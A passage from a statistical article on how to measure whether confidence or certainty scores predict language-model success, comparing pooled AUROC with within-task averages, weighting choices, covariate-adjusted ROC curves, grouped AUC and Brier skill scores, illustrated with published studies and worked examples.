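| S_k × F_k (pairs) | 0.66 | What share of all within-task pairs does it order correctly? |
| S_k (successes) | 0.79 | How often does a random success outscore a random failure from its own task? |
| F_k (failures) | 0.67 | How often does a random failure score below a random success from its own task? |

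The pair-weighted mean is low because the medium task has the lowest AUROC and 65% of the pairs.

Ghinassi and colleagues weighted tasks equally, which makes sense when the tasks represent kinds of work that matter equally, regardless of how many items each contains. Weighting by item count suits a user who expects future items to come from the tasks in the same proportions as in the test set. The two means agree here only because the tasks are the same size.

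Pair weights give the within-task AUROC that appears in the decomposition of pooled AUROC, so they are the right choice for comparing within-task and pooled figures. They are higher for tasks with success rates near 0.5 and grow with the square of the number of items in a task. If the easy task had 1,000 items at the same success rate, it would have 83% of the items but 93% of the pairs.

Equal weights can make the mean depend heavily on a few failures. If one of the easy task's five failures moved from below every success to above them all, the equal-weight mean would fall by 0.067 and the pair-weighted mean by only 0.025.

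### Tasks with only successes or only failures

AUROC is undefined for a task without failures or without successes, because the task has no success-failure pairs. Such tasks have a pair weight of zero, so they drop out of the pair-weighted mean automatically. With equal or item weights, the analyst has to exclude them, as Zhou and colleagues did in their study of token-level certainty, where each question was a task with many sampled answers. The average then describes only the tasks on which the evaluated model both succeeds and fails.

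The table shows how likely a question is to remain in such an average, given the model's chance of answering it correctly on each attempt.

| Chance of success | Mixed outcomes in 10 attempts | Mixed outcomes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 39% |

The figures are the same for very hard questions, with chances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

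Suppose a strong model has a 0.99 chance of success on 80 questions and a 0.50 chance on another 20. With ten attempts at each question, about 28 questions will have mixed outcomes, including all or nearly all of the 20 hard ones. Hard questions make up 20% of the test set but 72% of the questions in the average. For a very weak model, the average instead overrepresents the easiest questions.

Comparing within-task averages for two evaluated models is risky because the averages may cover different questions. The strong model's average excludes easy questions that it always gets right, while the weak model's excludes hard questions that it always gets wrong. An analyst can use only the questions on which both models have mixed outcomes, although few may remain. Zhou and colleagues also used a common set of questions for one of their checks, which compared discrimination within questions with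 discrimination between them.

Another option is to give the excluded tasks an AUROC of 0.5, but this would pull the average towards 0.5 as the model improved, regardless of the predictor. It is better to report how many tasks and items the average leaves out. The Brier score is still defined for these tasks, so it can show whether the predictor gave nearly every item a high probability of success.

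### Uncertainty and noisy tasks

An analyst can estimate the uncertainty of a within-task mean by repeatedly resampling each task's items with replacement and recalculating the mean. This shows how much the mean would vary with other items from the same tasks. In the example, the formula given earlier yields a standard error of about 0.04 for both the equal-weight and the pair-weighted mean.

Applying the result to other tasks adds a second source of uncertainty, so the analyst should resample whole tasks. The three AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the standard error of their equal-weight mean is 0.15/√3, or 0.09. This standard error is itself unreliable because it comes from only three tasks. A 95% interval based on the t distribution, which allows for this, extends 0.38 on either side of the mean of 0.73. That range is consistent with anything from worse than chance to perfect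 ranking on an average task.

Items within a task may also be related. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, analysed two hearing tests on newborns, with up to two ears per baby. They resampled babies instead of ears because a baby's two ears are not independent. Similarly, if a task has several sampled answers per question, the analyst should resample questions instead of individual answers.

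The hearing data also show that two predictors can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same items. After adjustment for age and sex, the two hearing tests had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.601, each with a standard error of 0.026. The standard error of the difference was 0.021 because both tests were given to the same babies. It would have been 0.037 with two separate samples.

Weighting each task by the precision of its AUROC, a seemingly natural way to deal with small tasks, can give a small task too much weight if its standard error happens to be low. Meta-analyses often use weights of 1/σ_k², where σ_k is the standard error of estimate k. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tried several weights on a model that predicted death within six months of a brain injury, using data on 2,081 patients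 in 35 European treatment centres, each with more than five deaths. The mean within-centre result, measured by an extension of AUROC to survival times, was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with inverse-variance weights. Part of the difference came from one small centre with an unusually low standard error.

Weighting by inverse variance has the opposite effect in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas. Cacioli reports that the mean AUROC for natural science across 33 models falls from 0.662 with equal weights to 0.534 with inverse-variance weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro's natural science result is based on only seven errors, but its misleadingly narrow interval would give it about 56 times the weight of a result with an interval of the atlas's median width. A task can therefore have a low estimated standard error because its few failures happen to have the same score, which is a poor reason to give it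 more weight.

Requiring a minimum number of failures is a cruder safeguard. When Cacioli excluded combinations of model and subject group with fewer than ten errors, 170 of the 198 remained, and the mean AUROCs for applied subjects, formal reasoning and natural science each changed by less than 0.02. But only 18 of the 33 models still had results for all six subject groups. This rule mainly excludes strong models, and for a very weak model the analyst would need a minimum number of successes instead.

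van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true AUROC varies between tasks. If τ² is the variance of the true values, each task has a weight of 1/(σ_k² + τ²). When τ² is large, the weights are nearly equal and a single low standard error can't dominate. For the European centres this gave a mean of 0.77 and a 95% prediction interval from 0.60 to 0.95 for the true value at another centre. For 21 Asian centres the mean was 0.75 and the interval was 0.67 to 0.83. If a user wants to apply a success predictor to a new task, such an interval is more informative than the mean alone.

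The same variances can improve the estimate for an individual task. Partial pooling moves each task's AUROC towards the overall mean, and noisier estimates move further. In its simplest form, the task's own result has a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ_k²), and the overall mean has the rest. Suppose the true AUROCs vary around 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the easy task's 0.90 has a standard error of 0.09. Both weights are then 1/2, so the new estimate is about 0.82.

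van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, tested a more elaborate version. They fitted a logistic regression in which each centre had its own intercept and slope, drawn from a common distribution, and calculated the AUROC implied by the fitted probabilities. In simulations of 40 centres with 200 patients each, the average root mean squared error was 0.028, against 0.047 for separate AUROCs.

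However, partial pooling slightly increased the error for the centre with the lowest true value, 0.664, where estimates were 0.051 too high on average. Partial pooling can therefore make a predictor look acceptable on the tasks where it works worst, which matters if the analysis is meant to find those tasks.

### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient's age or hospital affects a test result. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein used in screening for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels even without cancer. The pooled ROC curve therefore includes discrimination that comes from age.

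Their covariate-adjusted curve compares each man with cancer only with cancer-free men of the same age. It uses a different PSA threshold for each age, chosen so that the same share t of cancer-free men test positive at every age. The curve then plots the share of all men with cancer who test positive against t. For a success predictor, the task takes the place of age. If successes are the positive class,

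adjusted ROC(t) = Σ (S_k / S) × ROC_k(t),

where ROC_k is the curve for task k and S is the total number of successes. The area under the adjusted curve is the success-weighted mean of the task AUROCs, which is 0.79 in the three-task example. If the analyst instead makes failures the positive class and reverses the scores, every task keeps the same AUROC but the adjusted area becomes 0.67. A published figure therefore needs to specify the positive class, which is unnecessary for ordinary AUROC.

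The adjustment can raise or lower the result. Janes and colleagues simulated a test that was equally accurate at two centres but gave higher readings at one of them. When 83% of patients at that centre had the disease and 36% at the other, the pooled curve was above the curve the centres shared, because the readings partly indicated which centre a patient came from, and this helped to predict disease. When half the patients at each centre had the disease, the pooled curve was below the shared curve, because the difference between centres only added noise.

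The adjusted curve applies to a user who knows each item's task and can set a separate threshold for each. Janes and colleagues prefer to report the share of cases that the test detects at a fixed false-positive rate. They don't consider the area under the curve clinically relevant, because doctors don't have to decide which of two patients has the disease. For someone looking for a model's failures, the equivalent measure is the share of failures flagged when the false-alarm rate is, say, 10% in every task.

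### Grouped AUC in advertising and recommendation

Online shops predict whether a user will click on an advertisement, and some users click much more often than others. In *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2017) reported that a higher AUC (their name for AUROC) in testing could lead to worse performance on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They suspected that users who never click, and page positions that few people notice, were distorting the AUC.

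Their solution, Group AUC, starts with a separate AUC for each combination of user and position. They drop combinations with only clicks or no clicks and average the rest, weighting each by its number of impressions (times an advertisement appeared) or clicks. These correspond, respectively, to the item weights and success weights in the three-task example. Grouping adjusts for differences in how often people click and how visible each position is. This suits the application because the site only chooses between advertisements for one user at a time.

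*Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) groups by user alone and weights each user's AUC by impressions. It calls the result just "AUC", which could mislead readers who compare its figures with pooled ones. *DAIAN* (2026) reports both pooled AUC and the impression-weighted version, now usually called GAUC.

The two measures can give very different impressions of progress. *All-domain Moveline Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) compares several click predictors on industrial data:

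| Predictor | Pooled AUC | GAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.7216 | 0.6584 |
| Deep Interest Network | 0.7410 | 0.6595 |
| SIM | 0.7458 | 0.6657 |

The Deep Interest Network beats Wide&Deep by 0.0194 on pooled AUC but only 0.0011 on GAUC. As a share of Wide&Deep's margin above 0.5, the gains are 8.8% and 0.7%. Nearly all of the pooled gain must therefore come from comparing impressions of different users, which helps little in choosing an advertisement for any one user. Moving from the Deep Interest Network to SIM improves GAUC slightly more than pooled AUC, so a small pooled gain can accompany a larger gain within users.

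### How finely to divide the items

Each finer division of the items removes another kind of knowledge from within-task AUROC.

| Items grouped by | Knowledge that can still raise AUROC |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which subjects, questions and attempts are likely to fail |
| Subject | Which questions and attempts within a subject are likely to fail |
| Difficulty band | What separates questions of similar difficulty, and which attempts are likely to fail |
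| Single question, sampled repeatedly | Which attempts are likely to fail |

A predictor that reads only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so its AUROC within a single question is exactly 0.5. This doesn't matter when the predictor is used to decide which questions to send to a human, but it makes the predictor useless for choosing the best of several answers to one question.

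Broad groups can still mix tasks of unequal difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted their 38 tasks into eight domains, such as coding and science, and analyzed results mainly by domain. A domain contains two to five tasks at each difficulty level, so a rating can have a high AUROC within a domain partly because it reflects which tasks are easier.

MMLU subjects with similar content do not necessarily have similar AUROC patterns either. Cacioli checked whether the pattern of AUROCs across models was similar from one subject to another. The mean correlation between subjects was 0.173, whether or not they were in the same content group. Averages over these groups may still be useful summaries, but they are weak evidence about any particular subject.

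Finer groups also contain fewer failures each. If a model with a success rate of 0.95 answers 1,500 questions spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects, it makes about 1.3 errors per subject. Even if all the subjects were equally difficult, about a quarter would have no errors, so their AUROC would be undefined.

When a test set has no task labels, an analyst can build difficulty bands from other models' results. For each item, the analyst calculates the share of other models that answered correctly, then sorts the items into bands by this share and computes the evaluated model's AUROC within each band. The analyst must exclude the evaluated model from the shares because otherwise its own outcomes would help define the bands, and the band of items that every model solved would contain none of its failures.

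These bands remove much of the items' general difficulty and leave mainly what is specific to the evaluated model. This helps test whether a model's stated confidence reflects knowledge of its own abilities, since any capable observer might recognise a hard question. If the other models are close relatives of the evaluated model, they will share many of its particular weaknesses, and the bands will remove those too.

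Difficulty is also part of what a good predictor should detect, so very fine bands can make a good predictor look useless. Suppose the evaluated model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a predictor gives every item its exact chance. No predictor that scores items before the attempt could do better. If the analyst sorts the items by their true chances into B bands of equal width, two random items in a band differ by 1/(3B) on average. Applying the earlier formula for task-average predictors within each band, and weighting by pairs, gives

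within-band AUROC = 1/2 + B/(2B² + 1).

| Bands | Within-band AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.52 |

The predictor is the same in every row, and its scores are always the true probabilities. Bands based on other models' results would be less exact and would usually lower its AUROC less, but they would still lower it.

Two examples from Janes and Pepe show how adjusting for a covariate can make different predictors look equally good. In one, a medical marker and a covariate each separate cases from controls by 1.5 standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.9. These values imply an AUROC of 0.86 for the marker alone and about 0.60 after adjustment. In the other, the marker separates the groups by only 0.5 standard deviations and is almost unrelated to the covariate. Its AUROC is 0.64 alone and also about 0.60 after adjustment. The first marker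 would be far more useful to a doctor who didn't have the covariate.

The strata should reflect information the user will have when making a decision. A user who knows only each question's subject needs the AUROC within subjects, even if other models' results could support finer strata. If a difficulty estimate will be available, the analyst can also combine it with the predictor and measure how much the AUROC improves over the estimate alone. Janes and Pepe call this improvement the incremental value and point out that it can be small even when the adjusted ROC curve is good, or large even when the curve is poor.

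An analyst can also report discrimination at several levels. If a test set has repeated attempts at questions from several subjects, each success-failure pair comes from the same question, from different questions in one subject, or from different subjects. Calculating the share of correctly ordered pairs separately for each group shows how well a predictor tracks difficulty without mixing this with how well it distinguishes attempts at the same question.

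## Studies that report pooled and within-task results together

Zhou and colleagues split success-failure pairs this way in their study of token-level certainty. They used five open models and 258 questions. Sixty questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students (30 each from 2024 and 2025), and 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Each model answered each question 512 times, so the researchers could compare right and wrong answers both within the same question and across different questions.

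### Repeated answers to one question

The paper's main score is the logit gap between a model's first and twentieth choices of token, averaged over the whole answer. For each model and question set, the paper calculates what it calls concordance, the share of success-failure pairs that are ordered correctly, separately for pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions. All pairs have equal weight, so the two concordances are the components of pooled AUROC.

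The table averages the results over the three question sets. The last column gives the average same-question AUROC when every question has equal weight instead.

| Evaluated model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled AUROC | Same question, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.656 |
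| Gemma 4 26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.529 |
| Mean | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.615 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs are answers to different questions, so the pooled column is almost identical to the one before it. If the logit gap ranked the answers to each question perfectly and nothing else changed, the mean pooled AUROC would rise only from 0.799 to about 0.803.

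The difference between the two kinds of concordance is 0.218, with a 95% interval from 0.158 to 0.264. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling whole questions, because the 15,360 answers a model gave to one AIME round come from only 30 questions. Different-question concordance was higher in all 60 combinations of model, question set and the four certainty scores, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

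Pooled AUROC ranks the models differently from same-question concordance. Gemma 4 26B is well ahead of GPT-OSS-20B on pooled AUROC (0.763 against 0.684), but its same-question concordance is lower and no better than chance. In the equal-weight column, Gemma 4 26B is ahead again. By majority vote, it scores about 93% on AIME 2024 and 97% on AIME 2025, so it probably has few questions in either round with a good mix of right and wrong answers. The two rounds make up two thirds of its equal-weight average, so that average depends heavily on how those few questions are weighted.

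Question sets also differ more on pooled AUROC than on same-question AUROC. The mean pooled AUROC is 0.852 on AIME 2024 (maths) and 0.712 on GPQA-Diamond (science), a gap of 0.14. The same-question figures are 0.598 and 0.565, a gap of 0.03. Most of the pooled gap comes from how well certainty separates questions, so the pooled results alone could make certainty look like a much better guide to the correctness of maths answers than of science answers.

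The choice of certainty score also matters. Negative entropy, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a few tokens, has a mean pooled AUROC of 0.707 but a same-question concordance of 0.509, where 0.5 is chance.

Part of the between-question advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap over all the answers to each question and checked how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average. The result was 0.740. It fell to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, which were 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. The equal-weight same-question AUROC is 0.615, and the interval for the difference between it and 0.666 runs from −0.007 to 0.112. The 0.740 figure depends heavily on very easy and very hard questions, but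 it is still valid because real workloads contain such questions.

### Question sets with different success rates

Ghinassi and colleagues compared pooled and averaged results at a coarser level. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small open model, each gave six answers to every question in four sets: audio, visual, multiple-choice audio-visual and open-ended audio-visual. Success rates ranged from roughly 0.4 on the open-ended set to over 0.8 on the visual set. These rates are probably Gemini's, because MiniCPM's accuracy-rejection curves suggest that the multiple-choice set was its hardest.

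The researchers tested several ways to estimate whether the most common answer was right. Self-Probing asks the evaluated model for the probability that its answer is correct. Semantic Volume measures how much the six answers differ in meaning. The researchers' own scores use a separate embedding model, which turns text, images and sounds into vectors. Grounding scores measure how closely the reasoning steps match the images and sounds, and coherence scores how closely they match each other and the answer. The chain score selects or combines these scores using a validation set.

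The table compares pooled AUROC with two averages over the four sets. The last column is calculated from the published AUROCs and the number of test questions in each set.

| Answers from | Method | Pooled | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | Self-Probing | 0.698 | 0.656 | 0.675 |
| MiniCPM | Chain score | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.661 |
| Gemini | Semantic Volume | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.604 |
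| Gemini | Average grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 | 0.614 |

With MiniCPM's answers, Self-Probing falls from 0.698 to 0.656 and no longer beats the chain score. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that a model tends to state higher confidence on the sets where it succeeds more often, which raises pooled AUROC just as discrimination within the sets would.

The equal-weight mean also changes how much each set counts. The open-ended set has 200 of the 2,984 test questions but gets a quarter of the weight, and Self-Probing does worst on it (0.593). When each set is weighted by its number of questions, Self-Probing's mean is 0.675 and it still ranks ahead of the chain score. The change in weights therefore accounts for nearly half of Self-Probing's fall and for the change in rank.

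The reversal for Gemini is more convincing. Semantic Volume beats average grounding by 0.025 on the pooled data but trails it with either set of weights.

Pooling also changed which components of the chain score seemed important. On pooled data, removing the maximum grounding score lowered performance the most, and grounding scores alone did better than coherence scores alone. On the equal-weight average, removing one of the coherence scores lowered performance the most, and coherence scores alone did better than grounding scores alone (0.610 against 0.603). The evidence for the second ordering is weak, because the largest loss on the average was 0.013, all from a drop of 0.054 on the 200 open-ended questions.

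A confidence score can fail completely on one set even when its pooled AUROC is above chance. Ghinassi and colleagues used agreement among Gemini's six answers as the confidence score and found a pooled AUROC of 0.599. On the audio set the AUROC was 0.451, so greater agreement went with slightly more errors. The Metacognitive Profile Atlas reports an overall AUROC of 0.712 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

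Pooling also seems to hide a good ranking in one of the omnimodal results. For MiniCPM's answers, the maximum grounding score has an average AUROC of 0.658 but a pooled AUROC of 0.463. However, another table in the paper gives 0.637 for what appears to be the same pooled figure, so 0.463 may be an error.

### Do the differences between sets cancel?

Ghinassi and colleagues kept some analyses pooled, partly because they had computed certain results only for the pooled data and partly because they expected differences between sets to largely cancel out when two methods score the same questions.

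In the paper's own paired comparison on pooled data, Self-Probing beat the reasoning-based scores on MiniCPM's answers by 0.039 (p = 0.003). When the sets are weighted equally, all six of those scores average within 0.005 of Self-Probing. Even when the sets are weighted by their number of questions, Self-Probing leads the chain score by only 0.014. Much of the pooled lead therefore seems to come from comparisons between sets, which did not cancel out.

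Cancellation is more plausible when two methods use mostly the same information. The chain score adjusts the votes of the six answers, so it starts from the same vote counts as plain agreement. With Gemini's answers, it beats plain agreement by 0.016 in the pooled comparison and by 0.012 on the equal-weight average.

The researchers tested how much the reasoning-based scores add to those vote counts by comparing only questions whose most common answer had the same share of the votes. The AUROC of average grounding on Gemini's visual questions fell from 0.732 to 0.575, and that of a coherence score on MiniCPM's open-ended questions fell from 0.727 to 0.601. Most of the apparent predictive power of these two scores therefore came from information already in the vote. Semantic Volume remained predictive on Gemini's audio questions, with an AUROC of 0.756 among questions with equal vote shares.

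### When one dataset dominates

Alves and Vermeersch's Gemma classifier has a pooled AUROC of 0.88 over 10,705 answers from two datasets, but 98.5% of those answers come from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. The other 164 come from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

| Dataset | Answers | Success rate | AUROC | 95% interval |
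|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10,541 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87–0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 164 | about 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |
| Pooled | 10,705 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87–0.89 |

Pooling doesn't inflate the score here, even though the success rates are quite different, because about 95% of the success-failure pairs come from within SQuAD. Fewer than one in 2,000 come from within TruthfulQA. The overall score therefore mainly reflects performance on SQuAD and gives almost no information about how the classifier handles misconceptions. Alves and Vermeersch acknowledge this and publish the separate figures.

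The classifier's results on six datasets that were not in its training data are a better test of pooling. The table compares the classifier with the average probability that Gemma assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| Dataset | Answers | Success rate | Classifier's AUROC | Token probability's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 1,502 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DROP | 1,423 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
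| DuoRC | 1,501 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| RACE | 674 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| RelationExtraction | 2,122 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| TextbookQA | 1,502 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Equal-weight mean | | | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Pooled | 8,724 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Pooling raises the classifier's AUROC by 0.01 and the token probabilities' AUROC by 0.03, so the classifier's lead looks slightly smaller. With these sizes and success rates, a task-average predictor would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.65, far below the classifier's 0.83. The classifier's AUROC is also at least 0.76 on every dataset. These results are good evidence that it can rank answers within a dataset, although both authors work for the consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

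Each question here has only one answer, so the within-dataset scores don't compare different answers to the same question. A classifier could reach 0.88 on SQuAD just by recognising hard questions. In that respect, the SQuAD figure is comparable to the pooled AUROCs of Zhou and colleagues, which also mix questions from a single set, but not to their same-question results.

### Hospitals and human observers

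The same problem can arise in medical imaging, because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have a given disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well neural networks trained to detect pneumonia work at other hospitals.

Tests at other hospitals are useful because they can expose a network that recognises only where an X-ray was taken. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the X-rays at one hospital and 1% at another show pneumonia, and that a test set contains equal numbers from each. A network that scored images only by hospital, giving higher scores to the first, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.78. At a third hospital, the AUROC would compare only images from the same place, and it would be 0.5 if the network gave them all the same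 score.

Psychologists can create a similar effect by mixing easy and hard trials in one experiment. In the signal detection model described earlier, an ideal observer's confidence ratings have a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 on hard trials (d′ = 1) and 0.90 on easy trials (d′ = 3). If half the trials are easy and half are hard, the pooled type-2 AUROC is 0.78, while the pair-weighted mean of the two values is 0.72. The pooled value is higher because the evidence on easy trials usually falls farther from the midpoint, so the observer is more confident on easy trials, which are also more often correct.

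An observer with the same overall success rate of 0.81 on trials of constant difficulty would have a type-2 AUROC of 0.77, almost the same as the pooled value. Mixing difficulties therefore does little harm in this example to comparisons between people with equal overall success rates, but it does overstate how well the observer can tell right from wrong responses among trials of equal difficulty.

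### When ranking across tasks is useful

Knowing which items are hard helps anyone who must choose among items from different tasks. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 of 1,000 answers, half from a task with a success rate of 0.95 and half from a task with a success rate of 0.60. A random selection would contain about 23 errors, while 100 answers from the harder task would contain about 40. A predictor that recognises only the task would therefore nearly double the number of errors found, a gain that its within-task AUROC of 0.5 would not reflect. In a mixed queue, cross-task pairs represent choices the reviewer has to make.

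This defence of pooled scores holds only if the test set contains the same mix of tasks as the queue, because a predictor that recognises only the task is useless when all the answers come from one task. Even then, a reviewer who already knows each task's success rate could choose the harder task without a predictor.

Even for a mixed queue, pooled AUROC can miss that a shared threshold works poorly on some tasks. With a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained accepted 94% of the correct answers on RelationExtraction but only 21% of those on TextbookQA. Its AUROC on TextbookQA was 0.82, so it ranked those answers well but gave them scores that were too low. The shared threshold would send most of the correct TextbookQA answers to a human, which neither the pooled AUROC of 0.83 nor the equal-weight mean of 0.82 reflects.

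### Using question difficulty to save computation

Question difficulty should also help in allocating a compute budget. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers to a question and take the most frequent one. Zhou and colleagues used certainty to decide how many answers to sample for each question.

Their method averages the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each answer. An answer passes if this average exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each model using a different set of maths problems. Sampling stops when 32 answers have passed or the model has produced 256 in total. Hard questions tend to produce more low-certainty answers, so they receive more samples. The final vote includes every valid answer, whether or not it passed, and gives more weight to answers with a larger logit gap over their last 500 tokens.

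The early score is a good test case because almost all the information it contains is about the question. Averaged over the first 1,000 tokens, it has a same-question AUROC of 0.500, but it scores 0.723 at ordering questions by success rate, nearly as high as the 0.740 for complete answers.

The researchers simulated the method by replaying stored answers in random order. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models and three question sets.

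| Sampling | Choice of answer | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 answers | Majority vote | 78.71% | 100% |
| 128 answers | Majority vote | 78.63% | 50% |
| 32 answers | Majority vote | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early certainty | Majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early certainty | Vote weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 256 answers | Vote weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |

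The complete method raises accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and uses 82.4% fewer tokens. Most of this benefit comes from sources other than knowing which questions are hard. All of the gain in accuracy comes from the weighted vote. With an ordinary majority vote, allocation by early certainty is 0.27 percentage points less accurate than sampling 256 answers to every question.

Most of the token saving comes from the choice of baseline. Taking 32 answers to every question uses 87.5% fewer tokens than taking 256 and lowers accuracy by only 0.44 points. Allocating answers by early certainty recovers 0.17 of those points but uses 41% more tokens than the fixed 32. With that many tokens, every question could have about 45 answers. Judging by the results for 32 and 128 answers, this would probably give an accuracy of 78.3% to 78.4%, so the information about difficulty adds roughly 0.1 points.

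Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, allocation raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 1.05 points but lowered the other four models' accuracy by 0.47 to 0.89 points.

The experiment therefore supports the defence only weakly. Early certainty directed more samples to harder questions for all five models, as intended. But extra samples barely improved the majority vote on these questions, so there was little to gain from distributing them better. Early certainty could be more useful where extra computation helps more, or where a stronger model can be used instead of taking another sample.

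### Choosing among answers to one question

A question's difficulty is the same for all of its answers, so it can't help choose among them. Choosing requires comparing answers to the same question, and certainty performs poorly in those comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the single answer with the highest self-certainty. This score is similar to the logit gap, and both have an average same-question AUROC of 0.615. With 256 answers per question, the rule was 73.85% accurate, 4.86 points below a majority vote. On AIME 2025, the gap was nearly ten points (71.53% against 81.40%).

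Even when a certainty score is better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers, picking the highest-scoring answer can be less accurate than a majority vote. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and its certainty scores for correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with equal spread and a same-question AUROC of 0.6. The most certain of 256 answers is then correct about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a random answer and more than 99% for a majority vote, which uses all 256 answers.

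Choosing the most certain answer can be more accurate than majority voting when the model is usually wrong. If the model answers a question correctly only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, the majority vote is nearly always wrong, while the most certain answer is correct about 64% of the time.

Weighted voting counts how many answers agree and uses certainty to adjust the count modestly. When self-certainty scores set the weights, voting over the same 256 answers was 79.63% accurate, compared with 73.85% when those scores were used to pick the single most certain answer.

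Accuracy after voting is also a poor measure of discrimination. Zhou and colleagues give the example of five answers to one question, four of which make the same mistake. If the correct answer has a certainty of 2 and each of the others has a certainty of 1, certainty ranks the answers perfectly, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2.

Certainty near the end of an answer is better than certainty near the beginning at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The average same-question AUROC is 0.638 for the last 500 tokens, compared with 0.500 for the first 1,000. Weighting votes by late certainty, after early allocation, improved accuracy over a majority vote by 2.58 points for Gemma 4 E4B and by 0.50 for GPT-OSS-20B. For Gemma 4 26B, whose same-question concordance over complete answers was no better than chance, accuracy barely changed, at 90.86% against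 90.87%.

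## Skill scores against each task's own success rate

Within-task AUROC removes the advantage of knowing which tasks are easy, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. A Brier skill score can make the same adjustment for probabilities if its baseline is each task's own success rate instead of the overall rate.

### Splitting the baseline's error

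A constant prediction of the overall success rate q has a Brier score of q(1 − q). If task k holds a share w_k of the items and has a success rate of p_k, Murphy's decomposition, with tasks as the groups, splits this score in two:

q(1 − q) = Σ w_k p_k(1 − p_k) + Σ w_k (p_k − q)².

The first term is the mean uncertainty within tasks, which is also the Brier score of the task-average predictor. The second is the variance of the task success rates, which equals the error that someone can remove just by knowing which task an item comes from.

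For two tasks of equal size with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

| Predictor | Brier score | Skill against the overall rate | Skill against the task rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0.25 | 0 | −1.78 |
| Task-average | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Some knowledge of items | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third predictor has a skill of 0.68 against the usual baseline, but simply predicting each of the two tasks' own success rates would score nearly as high. Compared with that simple forecast, the predictor reduces error by only a ninth.

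The two skill scores are related. Let R be the variance of the task rates divided by q(1 − q), which is 0.64 here. Then

1 − overall skill = (1 − R) × (1 − skill against task rates).

A reader who knows the size and success rate of each task can therefore convert a published skill score. On these two tasks, an overall skill of 0.50 converts to −0.39, so the predictor would do worse than predicting each task's average. The usual baseline also compresses differences between predictors, because any gain in skill against the task rates is multiplied by 1 − R, here 0.36, in the overall score.

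R can be much smaller than this. It is about 0.06 on the six datasets that Alves and Vermeersch kept out of training, where success rates ranged from 0.50 to 0.82. The choice of baseline would barely change a Brier skill score on those datasets, although the task-average predictor has a pooled AUROC of about 0.65 there.

Even a small variance in success rate between tasks matters when a predictor has little skill. The effort ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected had a Brier score only 0.004 better than a constant prediction of each model's success rate. If the success rates of their tasks had a standard deviation above 0.063, the variance would exceed 0.004, and predicting each task's average would beat the effort ratings. That is very likely with tasks as varied as those in BIG-Bench. The ratings could still contain information about individual items, but using it would require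 recalibrating them.

### Two islands with no forecasters
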